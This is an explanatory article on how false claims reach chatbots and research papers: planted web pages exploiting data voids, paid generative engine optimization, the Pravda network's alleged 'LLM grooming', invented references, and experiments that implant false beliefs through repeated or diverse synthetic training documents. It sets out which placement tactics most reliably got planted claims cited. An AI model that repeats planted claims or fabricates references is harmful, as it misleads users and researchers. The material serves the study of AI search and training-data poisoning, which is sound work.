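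The team made the forgery easy to spot. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and one of the preprints' titles means roughly "Hyperpigmentation: A Real B.S. Design". Even so, chatbots were describing bixonimania as a real condition within weeks, Chris Stokel-Walker reported in *Nature* in April 2026. A journal paper then cited the preprints, and the journal later retracted the paper. The preprint server removed both preprints in April 2026, about two years after they went up.

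The journal paper is arguably the more worrying result because its reference stays in the literature, whereas a chatbot's answer disappears when the user closes the window. Anyone who followed the reference before the removal would have found a real document with a title and an author. The opioid letter spread similarly, through authors who seem not to have read it closely. The researchers who cited the preprints may have skimmed them, or taken the reference from a chatbot without opening it.

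### Did the chatbots learn it or look it up?

Osmanovic Thunström, who called preprints "academia's sort of tabloids", had not expected them to have so much influence in "the database". That could mean a model's training text or a search index, but the timing makes a search index much more likely. Crawling, cleaning and training take months, whereas a chatbot that searches the web can use a page as soon as a search engine has indexed it.

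Some answers may have come from neither route. A chatbot with no exposure to the word "bixonimania" may still produce a plausible definition from the word's sound and the wording of the question. Guesswork cannot explain an answer that repeats details found only in the planted pages, so testers should look for those details.

To show that a model had learned the claim in training, a tester would switch off search and ask for such a detail. A model whose training text ended before March 2024 should fail the same question. The tester would also ask both models about a second invented disease that no one had ever published anything about, to measure how often they guess.

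The removal of the preprints may not show whether a chatbot learned the claim in training or found it through search. A learned claim should outlast its source, but search systems can also keep using a page for a while after it is deleted. When researchers at Fudan University deleted their own planted articles in the experiment described below, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao was still citing some of them four days later, when the measurements ended. News coverage of the hoax also complicates testing, because the training data of a model trained on text from after April 2026 probably describes bixonimania as a fake disease. The most informative models to test are therefore those whose training text ends between mid-2024 and early 2026.

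### Data voids

In April 2024, a search for bixonimania could return little except what its inventors had written. Michael Golebiewski introduced the term "data void" in 2018 for subjects with so little written about them that a few pages decide what a search returns. His report with danah boyd on the idea covers ordinary search engines, and its examples show that a void doesn't require an invented word. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people posted false claims blaming left-wing groups before officials had released any information, and searches for the town's name returned those claims. In 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" returned different sets of pages about the same scandal. Someone can fill a void by using a phrase that reputable writers avoid or by publishing before they do.

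Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created 56 data voids and filled each with a single web page, as described in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. One page explained why all the small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red, citing a nonexistent Professor Benji Nato. Another used "dual-proof login" as a name for two-factor authentication. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each void in a neutral, an enthusiastic and an openly doubtful tone. They started ten days after the pages went online and repeated the questions daily until the results were fairly stable, on day 25. Of that day's 504 answers, 31% repeated the planted content or linked to the page, and most of those did both.

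The website that hosted the page made the largest difference. The planted content turned up in 56% of answers when the page was on a domain more than six years old, and in 29% when it was on a new site that the researchers had submitted to Google by hand. The 15 pages on new sites that no one had submitted never appeared. This result shows only that a chatbot's search can't return a page that the search engine hasn't found, so a lack of other pages on a subject isn't enough for a planted claim to appear in answers.

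Wording a question sceptically hardly helped the user. The success rate was 28% for sceptical questions and 31% for neutral ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But among answers that used or cited the planted page, 41% of those to sceptical questions expressed some caution, compared with 16% of those to neutral ones. Guerra and colleagues argue that a written answer can be more misleading than a list of links, because a list showing only a few odd blogs gives users a reason for suspicion that is harder to see in a fluent paragraph.

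### The Cactus Gravity Protocol

The Fudan experiment tested more search tools and planted several articles on each subject. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) first put 120 questions to ten Chinese and American AI search tools and recorded which websites the tools cited. They then tried to open accounts on 22 publishing sites that the tools cited often or widely. A newcomer could register and post fairly easily on 15 of them.

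In April 2026 the researchers posted articles about three subjects on nine such sites, with one article per subject on each site. The first subject was the Cactus Gravity Protocol, a made-up engineering method said to cut bubble formation in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%. The second was a keyboard that does not exist. The third was a real and much-discussed question, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, to which they added an invented statistic from an invented company. Before posting, they checked that the tools' answers did not already contain the invented details.

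| Planted subject | Tools that cited it within seven days | Answers citing a planted article, from the first citation on | Answers repeating a planted detail, from the first citation on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cactus Gravity Protocol | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| AI and junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The results fit the idea that planted articles do best where they have no competition, since many people have written about AI and programming jobs, and real keyboards compete with the fake one. But each row covers only one subject, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the subject's novelty, the competition and the kind of question all changed together, so they cannot say which mattered.

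The method also worked for subjects other than the Cactus Gravity Protocol. The researchers invented ten more, including a television show, a toy, a snack shop and a bookstore, and published only three posts on each. Within a week, nine of the ten had each been cited by at least one tool, and the typical subject reached about five tools. The exception was a scent-storage box, whose name the tools apparently misread. DeepSeek cited none of the ten, so the tools differ in how readily they cite new posts.

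More posts brought more citations, but with diminishing returns. An invented product with one post on the Chinese site Sohu received 24 citations across the tools, and a different one with 20 posts received 128, though the comparison is rough because the products differed. The choice of site seems to have mattered more than the number of posts. For five obscure travel destinations, the researchers put one article on a site the tools often cited and a matching article on one they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site always showed up first. The best of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts before any tool picked them up, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog received no citations within a week.

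Companies already sell this service, called generative engine optimization, which means getting a client's material into AI-written answers. Liu and colleagues paid one of them $14 to promote a made-up imaging technique. Within 28 minutes the company had published 13 posts on five sites, and an hour later the chatbot Doubao cited one of them and repeated the invented terms. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often the service works. But a user who checked Doubao's answer against the other posts would have found matching claims on five websites, all based on material from one client.

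Both experiments are limited because their questions contained the planted term, and almost no one asks about the Cactus Gravity Protocol without having heard of it. Guerra and colleagues assume the user has already been persuaded to look up the term, for example by a stranger praising an unknown supplement in a parents' forum. Their 31% is the chance that the answer then includes the planted page, and it does not measure how often ordinary users would come across such a page.

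### Millions of articles

The Pravda network, named after the Russian word for "truth", is a group of about 150 websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produce nothing original, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). When 20 of them carry the same story, they add 20 pages but no independent source. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, says that a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea manages the network.

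In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, warned that the network seemed aimed at chatbots more than at human readers, and called the tactic "LLM (large language model) grooming". There is some evidence of this aim, at least among the network's sympathisers. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who became a propagandist in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

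NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested whether ten leading chatbots would repeat 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread since April 2022. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in March 2025 that the chatbots did so 33% of the time. Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* gives the more exact figure of 33.55%, and reports that the chatbots refuted the claims in 48.22% of cases and gave no answer in 18.22%. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly.

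NewsGuard overstated the evidence when it wrote that the 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". An audit of 15 stories can show that chatbots repeat some of the network's claims, but not what happened to the other articles or that the chatbots would have answered differently if the network had never existed.

### The reply

Seven months later the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* published a much lower estimate. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

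| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Material | 15 false stories spread by the network | 13 questions, 5 of them based on NewsGuard's |
| Example of wording | "Why did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?" | "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" |
| Answers repeating a false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Full list of questions published | No | Yes |

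The wording probably explains a good part of the gap. Ukraine's president did not ban Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. A question that begins "Why did" presupposes the ban, so a chatbot has to contradict the user to answer correctly. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether it had happened and told the chatbot to begin with yes or no. Real users ask both kinds of question, so both wordings are valid, but they measure different things. *Talking points*, an investigation by the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue into how often chatbots draw on Russian state media, shows how much phrasing can matter (Maristany de las Casas, 2025). The Insider reports that the chatbots cited Russian state or state-linked sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for openly manipulative ones. These figures count citations, though to a wider group of sites, so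 they should be compared with the 8% and not the 34%.

The two audits also covered different chatbots. NewsGuard included smaller services such as Inflection's Pi and You.com's assistant, and it did not name the worst performers on the summary page with the headline figure. Timing may also have mattered. By late April, news reports about NewsGuard's audit had explained that several of the test stories were false. A chatbot with web search could find those reports, which would lower the rate without any change to the models.

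Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard did count refutations separately, so the criticism can only apply to borderline answers, such as those that described a claim as disputed. Without the coding rules, outsiders can't tell how many there were. These answers matter because Alyukov and colleagues found many of them themselves. Of the thirty answers that cited a Pravda site without supporting the false claim, about a third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one said plainly that it was a source of disinformation.

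### Grooming or a gap?

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain the Pravda citations better than grooming does. They asked three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers cited the network. Five questions taken from NewsGuard produced 14 citations in 160 answers. Another five copied details found only in Pravda stories, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and produced 20 citations in 160 answers. They reason that if the network had successfully groomed the chatbots, its sites should have appeared for the well-known claims too.

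This is good evidence about where the citations come from, but it explains less about the false answers. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never cited a Pravda site. Those answers may reflect claims Gemini learned in training, pages it used without listing them, or invention. The researchers think invention is unlikely because different chatbots gave the same false answers to the same questions, though they cannot rule it out. That argument is weaker for yes-or-no questions, since two chatbots that are both guessing will often agree.

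The choice between grooming and data voids is also partly a matter of definition. Sadeghi defines grooming as publishing so much low-quality content that AI systems retrieve and use it. By that definition, grooming has succeeded when a chatbot cites a Pravda article because no one else has covered the subject. Maristany de las Casas likewise describes data voids as the target of grooming. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda doesn't seem to aim at voids, because it translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whether or not Western media have covered it. That seems right about the network's method, but translating everything those sources publish will still fill some voids by accident.

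Neither audit can show whether models learned Pravda's claims in training, because the chatbots could search the web and a citation is evidence only of retrieval. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* identifies one way the claims could enter training data. Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly cited Pravda sites, and developers commonly train models on Wikipedia. A filter that removed all 150 sites would still leave the Wikipedia articles, which repeat the claims under a more trusted name. Lawfare describes similar laundering of stories from Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation. Those stories pass through layers of fringe outlets until they appear in search results.

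The chatbots in these audits, such as GPT-4o and Grok-2, are now well out of date. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the stories NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers, but two stories are too few to show a trend. Guerra and colleagues used newer models, including GPT-5.2, and still got their planted pages into almost a third of answers, but they did not test Pravda's claims.

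### What else is on the page

The experiments and audits suggest that the total number of copies matters less than what else a search finds. Even if crawlers had saved every article Pravda published in 2024, and none were duplicates, those articles would amount to less than 0.04% of the 9.7 billion documents in Olmo 3's deduplicated corpus. A chatbot's search can fill its few results with better pages when thousands of journalists have covered a subject, such as NATO's role in Ukraine, but a search about a supposed Armenian laboratory that only Pravda has described may find just one Pravda article.

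No one has yet properly tested the effect of competing pages by planting the same claim with and without them. Guerra and colleagues say that such a comparison would be difficult because subjects differ in so many other ways, and that planting falsehoods on a well-covered subject such as vaccines could do harm. Their one suggestive case is a nonsensical claim about a nail salon company, which they attached to the heavily reported Epstein files. It appeared in one of nine answers (11%), compared with 31% overall, but nine answers are too few to give this result much weight.

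If competition protects well-covered subjects, the obvious remedy for thinly covered ones is to supply some. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with news organisations to fill voids in advance, and that they pass warnings about thinly covered searches on to chatbots. Filling a void works once someone knows which term needs an explanation. Anyone who searches for bixonimania today will find articles saying that it is fake, but for two years they would have found little except the hoax. A warning could have appeared on the first day, because it depends only on how few independent sources a search returns. That count would have to allow for the fact that 13 posts on five websites can come from one customer.

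## References to papers that do not exist

The bixonimania preprints existed, so the researchers who cited them could have read them. Authors also cite papers that no one ever wrote, and they do so more often now that language models can produce convincing references. An invented paper is harder to expose than a real one that is misused, like the opioid letter. A reader who looks it up finds nothing, but that could also mean the paper is old or badly indexed. The reader may then find other papers that cite it.

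### The example that authors forgot to delete

Invented references spread before language models existed. Elsevier made up an article, "The art of writing a scientific article" (2000), by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, to show authors how to format a reference. Pieter Kroonenberg, an emeritus professor of statistics at Leiden University, found the reference in an Elsevier journal's guidelines for authors. He had a former colleague called Van de Geer, so he tried to find the article. It was supposedly in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications*, but the only journal with a similar name had started in 2002.

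Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, counted 398 citations in the Web of Science, a large citation database, to an article that does not exist. Nearly 90% were in conference papers, most of them from Procedia, Elsevier's series of conference proceedings. The article was a sample reference at the end of the template the conferences gave authors, and some authors didn't delete it. Fewer than one in 200 of the roughly 85,000 Procedia papers contained the mistake, but the series is so large that the nonexistent article still got more citations than most real ones.

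Forgotten template text does not explain every case. Anne-Wil Harzing, a professor of management, could read twelve of the most-cited papers on the list in full, and eight of them used the phantom to support a statement on an unrelated subject. In 2019 the total passed 500, and Harzing (2019), in *The phantom reference strikes again*, found the same misuse in eight of eleven recent journal articles. She suspects that numbered references made the error hard to notice, and that a bug in the typesetting software may have contributed. A number in a sentence doesn't show whose work it refers to. If the sample reference stayed at the top of the list, a citation numbered 1 would point to the phantom instead of the intended source.

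Most of these authors probably took the reference from a template rather than from each other. Copying from other papers' reference lists is also common, and Simkin and Roychowdhury measured it in 2003 using misprints. Two authors who mistype a page number will rarely make the same mistake, so a misprint that recurs in many papers suggests copying. One misprint appeared 78 times. According to Anagha Nair, writing for the publishing-services company Enago, they concluded that authors copy roughly 70–90% of citations from other reference lists. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* restates their estimate, saying that only about 20% of citing authors read the original.

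A reference to a paper that does not exist shows that the citing author did not read it. A copied misprint is weaker evidence, because an author can read a paper carefully and still copy its details from someone else's reference list to save typing.

### How a model invents a reference

A reference has a fixed form, with authors, a title, a journal or conference, and a year. *GhostCite* (2026), an analysis of citation validity, explains that a model fills this form with "high-probability token clusters", which are names and terms that often occur together in a field, such as the author Vaswani and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Each part can be a likely continuation of the parts before it even if the paper does not exist, and next-word training includes no check for this.

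In experiments from 2023 to 2025, 19.9% to 91.4% of the references that models supplied did not exist, depending on the model and the field. These rates are weak evidence of how common such references are in the scientific literature, because authors check some of what a chatbot gives them.

### 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured how many invented references appear in papers. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint archives, arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law), and from PubMed Central, a collection of life science articles. From PubMed Central, they drew a random tenth of recent peer-reviewed papers.

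Their software first searched for each cited title in two large open databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. A language model then set aside references to news articles, reports and other non-academic material, and extracted garbled titles again. That left 1.54% of references unmatched, and the researchers looked these up in Google Scholar.

A search can fail to find a real paper because the work is obscure or the software misread the title. This already happened in 2020, and the share of references with no match stayed fairly steady until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore took November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, as the baseline and counted only the later excess as invented, after adjusting for changes in which journals and conferences authors cited. If 3 in every 1,000 references had no match before ChatGPT and 7 in every 1,000 have none now, about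 4 in every 1,000 are probably invented, though the method can't identify which ones.

| Archive | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

They estimate 146,932 invented references across the four archives for 2025. Their data end in August, so the total includes a projection for the last four months that assumes exponential growth. Nearly two thirds of the August figure comes from PubMed Central, which has a low rate of invented references but is very large. Its papers had all passed peer review.

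An excess after November 2022 could have causes other than language models, such as a shift towards citing obscure work, but two further results make that unlikely to be the main explanation. Subfields of arXiv with more signs of AI writing in their abstracts also had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44). Eight students also searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each archive, and the share they judged imaginary broadly agreed with the estimate. The true number could well be higher, because the pipeline checks only titles, so it skips references without one and accepts real titles with false authors.

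Invented references are spread thinly across papers, so spot checks usually miss them. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. A reviewer who looks up five references from a list of 100 that contains two inventions will miss both about nine times in ten. The names are also unlikely to raise suspicion, because when an invented reference credits a real researcher, that person has on average 68.8% more publications than the researchers credited in comparable real references.

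Existing checks remove few invented references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 submissions that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in such papers were invented, several times the rate in accepted ones. But they estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv still pass moderation. This estimate is a weak test of the moderators, because they may look only at a title and abstract and do not audit reference lists.

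Editors and reviewers rarely remove invented references from papers that their journals publish. The researchers took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references, checked the published versions, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This figure covers only preprints that a journal accepted, so it doesn't measure how often journals reject papers that contain invented references.

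### Three citations are enough

When Google Scholar cannot match a reference to any document, it may create an entry from the reference itself, labelled as a citation. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, explains that these entries usually have a citation count but no abstract or link to the text. They are useful for real works that exist only in print, but they also put nonexistent papers in the index, where a hurried author may take them for real ones. Zhao and colleagues found that references to works known only from other papers' reference lists have risen steeply since 2024 in all four archives.

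Google Scholar can also attach an invented reference to a real work. In April 2026, Naddaf and Quill reported in *Nature* that Google Scholar had notified Guillaume Cabanac, who built the Problematic Paper Screener, of a new citation in the *International Dental Journal*. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI (permanent identifier) did not lead to the preprint.

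These entries create a weakness in the audit. The pipeline's last step accepts a reference as real if Google Scholar shows a citation-only entry with at least three citations, or if the exact title appears in at least three records. Zhao and colleagues chose three so that an invented reference could not pass merely because Google Scholar had indexed the paper that cited it. But once three papers cite the same invented reference, the pipeline can accept it in all of them, including the first. Elsevier's phantom reference, with over 500 citations, would almost certainly pass.

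Using a citation threshold is defensible for estimating a total. Zhao and colleagues say that their thresholds are imperfect and that they preferred to underestimate, and lowering the threshold to two citations does not remove the upward trend. But the threshold is a serious problem for studying whether invented references spread, because it removes a reference from the count once enough authors have repeated it. The students' check could not reveal this problem, since they looked only at references that the pipeline had rejected. The growth in citation-only entries is a partial substitute for measuring spread, but it combines titles mentioned once with titles mentioned dozens of times, and some of the works are real.

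A better rule would require evidence other than citations that the paper exists, such as a publisher's page or a library copy, because the three citations may have been copied from one another. Alternatively, citation-only works could stay in the unmatched group. Some of them are real, such as print-only books, but authors were citing those long before 2022, so the baseline would account for them.

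### A paper Ben Williamson did not write

In December 2025 Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh who edits an academic journal, received a manuscript that cited an article under his name. He had never written the article, "Education governance and datafication", which was dated 2021 and attributed to the *European Educational Research Journal*, though he had published in that journal and on those subjects. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes searching for the title and finding another version of the citation, which gave the year as 2022, named Nelli Piattoeva as co-author and placed the article in *Education and Information Technologies*. He and Piattoeva have written together, but never for that journal.

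By the time Tay examined it, the phantom reference had a Google Scholar entry with 43 citations. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and Tay suggests that a person may have created the reference by confusing two real works. He also warns that these papers come from very poor sources and their dates may be wrong. A paper from 2019 also could not have cited an article dated 2022, so either some dates are false or Google Scholar has grouped several versions of the reference under one entry.

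Later research on the same nonexistent paper suggests that the 43 citations need not all be copies. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises this research as showing that such references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. If so, two authors could independently get the same nonexistent paper from their chatbots. The versions Williamson found fit this explanation, since someone copying a reference would normally keep the journal. Citation counts in human loops grow because authors copy one another, but here they could also grow because many authors use similar models.

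Web search does not reliably solve the problem. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2, to find the paper, it returned an answer that the paper existed and pointed to a page from a journal that had cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake by finding a social media post that exposed it, but its answers changed with the wording of the question. Like "bixonimania", the fake paper's title was a data void, and most of the pages that mentioned it were citations.

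Tay describes a more dependable design that some academic search tools can use because they work from a fixed database of papers. Each passage in the database has an identifier. The model cites passages only by identifier, and an ordinary program checks that each identifier exists and replaces it with the stored reference. The model never writes a title or an author's name, so it can't invent one. It can still cite a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't support.

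No one knows whether models learn particular invented references in training. Zhao and colleagues warn of a loop in which "tomorrow's models will learn today's hallucinations", because developers often train models on the archives that Zhao's team studied. Tay thinks models are unlikely to learn invented references from past human errors, because each error makes up a tiny fraction of the training text, and he knows of no direct test. Rarity does not settle the question, because GPT-3 could complete "vegetative electron microscopy" after seeing perhaps only two garbled articles. Elsevier's phantom reference would be a good test case, because authors had cited it hundreds of times before language models could have invented it. A tester could turn search off and ask a model who wrote "The art of writing a scientific article".

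### From 17% to 0.14%

In November 2026 H. Kemal İlter withdrew his estimate that 17.0% of the citations in 50 recent surveys of research on language models could not be traced to any publication. A reader had asked how the figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of errors, and İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found that his software had produced the result. He had reported this "Phantom Rate" in January, argued that it was a lower bound, and used it to predict how errors would build up as later surveys reused earlier ones. It was more than forty times Zhao and colleagues' estimate for arXiv.

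The software read the references from PDF files. When it lost the space after a DOI, it joined the DOI to the next words, failed to find the result, and recorded a hallucination. It also treated pieces of tables and captions as citations, and it extracted no citations at all from 16 of the 50 papers. İlter traced all 939 supposed hallucinations. Automatic checks confirmed 652 as real works, 208 matched nothing in the papers' reference lists, and none of the remaining 79 was invented either.

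For the new audit, İlter used the source files that authors had uploaded to arXiv, which gave him 9,281 references from all 50 papers. When a lookup failed, he counted the reference as unchecked rather than fabricated. Software verified 8,645 references, and he judged another 326 individually with help from Anthropic's model Claude. He concluded that 13 of the 9,012 references he could check (0.14%) were fabricated. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the first audit had extracted nothing. The original software had flagged 939 citations but missed all 13 fabricated ones.

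Nine of the invented references were what İlter calls chimeric, meaning that they combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One cites Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, under its correct arXiv identifier, but with invented authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title. A program that looks up the identifier finds a real paper and may confirm the reference. An automatic comparison of authors' names flagged only two of the nine, partly because some altered titles no longer led to the real work. İlter had to read the entries to find the rest, and no one else independently checked his verdicts.

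Other auditors have also found that most flags are false alarms. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, confirmed only 30 invented references among 464 candidates. The audit required proof of fabrication, so it may have missed some, but 464 would still have been a very misleading estimate. Confirmed cases at the field's main conference rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

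Zhao and colleagues also took about 30% of their arXiv references from PDFs, so their software must have made some of the same mistakes. PDF extraction lost spaces and garbled titles before 2022 too, so they largely correct for this by subtracting the pre-2022 rate, which removes errors that stayed equally common. İlter's first audit had no earlier period to compare with, so every extraction error counted as an invented reference.

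İlter's corrected rate is lower than Zhao and colleagues' 0.39% for arXiv, but it is a rough estimate. Two papers contain 11 of the 13 invented references, and without those papers the rate would have been about 0.02%. His confidence interval, from 0.08% to 0.25%, is too narrow because it treats each reference as independent. İlter concludes from the clustering that bad references are concentrated in a few papers, which seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues' finding that they are widely spread. But only about 2% of the references in each of the two papers are invented, so both papers could count as lightly contaminated by Zhao and colleagues' measure.

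No one has measured how often later authors copy chimeric references. İlter suggests using their unusual combinations of title, authors and identifier as markers, much as Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints. The method would need adapting, because two authors with the same chimera may have asked similar models for help, whereas in 2003 a repeated misprint was good evidence that one author had copied another.

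## Does repetition alone change what a model asserts?

A false claim that appears on many web pages may also be well written, appear on respected sites or have no competing claims, so a model may assert it for reasons other than the number of copies. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers invent claims and control how often each one appears. Some put the copies in training text, and others put them in the prompt, where a chatbot's search results also go. Repetition can change answers in both cases, but the size of the change depends heavily on what the model has already learned and how the copies are worded.

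### Repetition in training text

The benchmark TruthfulQA (2021) tests models with questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Models often gave the popular wrong answer, and the largest models of the time generally did worst. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that models answered factual questions more accurately when the pretraining corpus contained more documents relevant to the question. Both results fit the idea that models assert what appears often in their training data. But neither isolates the effect of repetition, because popular misconceptions differ from other claims in more than frequency, and a count of relevant documents includes independent sources as well as copies.

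Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed most such differences by training small language models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability and divide the other half among the possible wrong ones. Krestnikov added up the probabilities of every wrong solution the error generator could have produced, because comparing the correct solution with only one of them would overstate the model's preference for truth. If a mistake can take ten forms, each gets about 5%, so the correct solution is more probable than any one of them even if the model has no preference for truth.

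When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solutions. When a single false rule produced all the errors in each type of problem, the correct solutions got 49%, about what copying the frequencies in the training data would give. The pattern was the same in models of up to 3 billion parameters, with 54.5–56.8% for random errors and about 50% for consistent ones. As the consistent error became more common, the model ranked the wrong answer above the correct one more often, from 72% of cases when the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions to 90% when it supplied 80%.

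This matters for the woozle effect because copied errors are consistent. Ten people who copy one wrong date all write the same year, whereas ten who misremember it separately will probably write several different years, which models like these would discount slightly. Krestnikov also found no discount when he consistently swapped names in Wikipedia paragraphs, such as Japan for France. The models were small, though, and correct answers did have some advantage over one false rule of a different design, so consistency cannot be the whole explanation.

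Developers often continue training an existing model on newer text, where a false claim has to displace something the model has already learned. In *Layer of Truth*, first posted in October 2025, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested this on four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They chose 52 established facts and paired each with a plausible wrong answer, such as "ball" instead of "puck" for what hockey players hit. They then produced passages in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, forums, social media and academic papers, and varied the share that gave the wrong answer.

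| Share of passages with the wrong answer | Model answers that repeated it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | Over 55%, and about 64% at most |

The paper's abstract gives the figure of over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results reach it only at 90% and above. At 50%, when true and false passages were equally common, at most a third of the answers were false, presumably because the models had learned the facts in their original training. Repetition did change what the models asserted, but it had to outweigh that earlier knowledge.

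As the false passages became more common, false answers mostly replaced correct ones, and the models did not become less definite. The share of answers that matched neither version stayed at roughly 25–35%. The change tended to come suddenly. With only false passages, a visible shift began after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. Some early versions of the altered models could justify the error, for example by claiming that helium has four protons.

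These conditions are extreme because the training text contained only passages about the chosen facts, whereas in a web crawl a false claim about hockey pucks would compete with millions of other pages. Scores on a test of common-sense reasoning also fell sharply, so the training damaged more than the targeted facts. Some of the supposedly false passages were arguably true. One announces a street hockey tournament and tells players to bring a rubber ball, which people often use for street hockey. Churina and colleagues varied the share of false passages but not the number of independent sources, so their results cannot show whether a model would respond differently to the two.

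### Why rewording matters

Reworded copies of a claim survive deduplication, and they may also teach a model more durably than exact copies. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), exact repetition improved models' performance up to about 20 exposures. Performance then levelled off and later dropped sharply as the models overfitted, fitting the particular text too closely to apply what they had learned in other contexts. Paraphrases kept helping up to about 40 exposures.

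This advantage appeared only in models with at least 7 billion parameters. It also nearly vanished when each training step used a large batch of text, probably because the other text in the batch prevented overfitting. Developers of large models normally use large batches, so exact copies that escape deduplication may be more effective than the small-batch results suggest.

Variety in the types of document that repeat a claim seems to matter more. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 on 40,000 AI-written documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that all presented the same false claim as established fact. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. A model trained to believe that cakes usually bake at 450°F, instead of 350°F, used 450°F when it wrote code for a smart oven. It also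 kept to the claim when another model argued against it for several turns.

Training on paraphrases of a single description worked less well. Slocum and colleagues say the diversity of the documents was a key reason the false facts carried over to new tasks. Successful woozles often appear in similarly diverse documents. The claim that opioids were rarely addictive, for example, appeared in research papers, a news magazine and sales training, each of which used it differently. Training on diverse documents was still much less reliable for flagrant falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

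### When answers and decisions come apart

If a model learns a false claim from short, repetitive statements, it may repeat the claim without using it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on text containing 1,000 false statements for each chosen country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For comparison, they trained the same models on text with true statements in the same places. After the false training, the models gave the wrong capital a higher probability than the right one in 95.8–100% of direct tests.

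Tian and Rizoiu used a guessing game with eight city cards to test whether the models would act on the error. A model answered seven yes-or-no questions from memory, each asking whether a country's capital was among four named cities. A program with a fixed rule then picked the card that best fit the answers. The training text never mentioned the game. The program picked the wrong capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often when the model had been trained on false text rather than truthful text.

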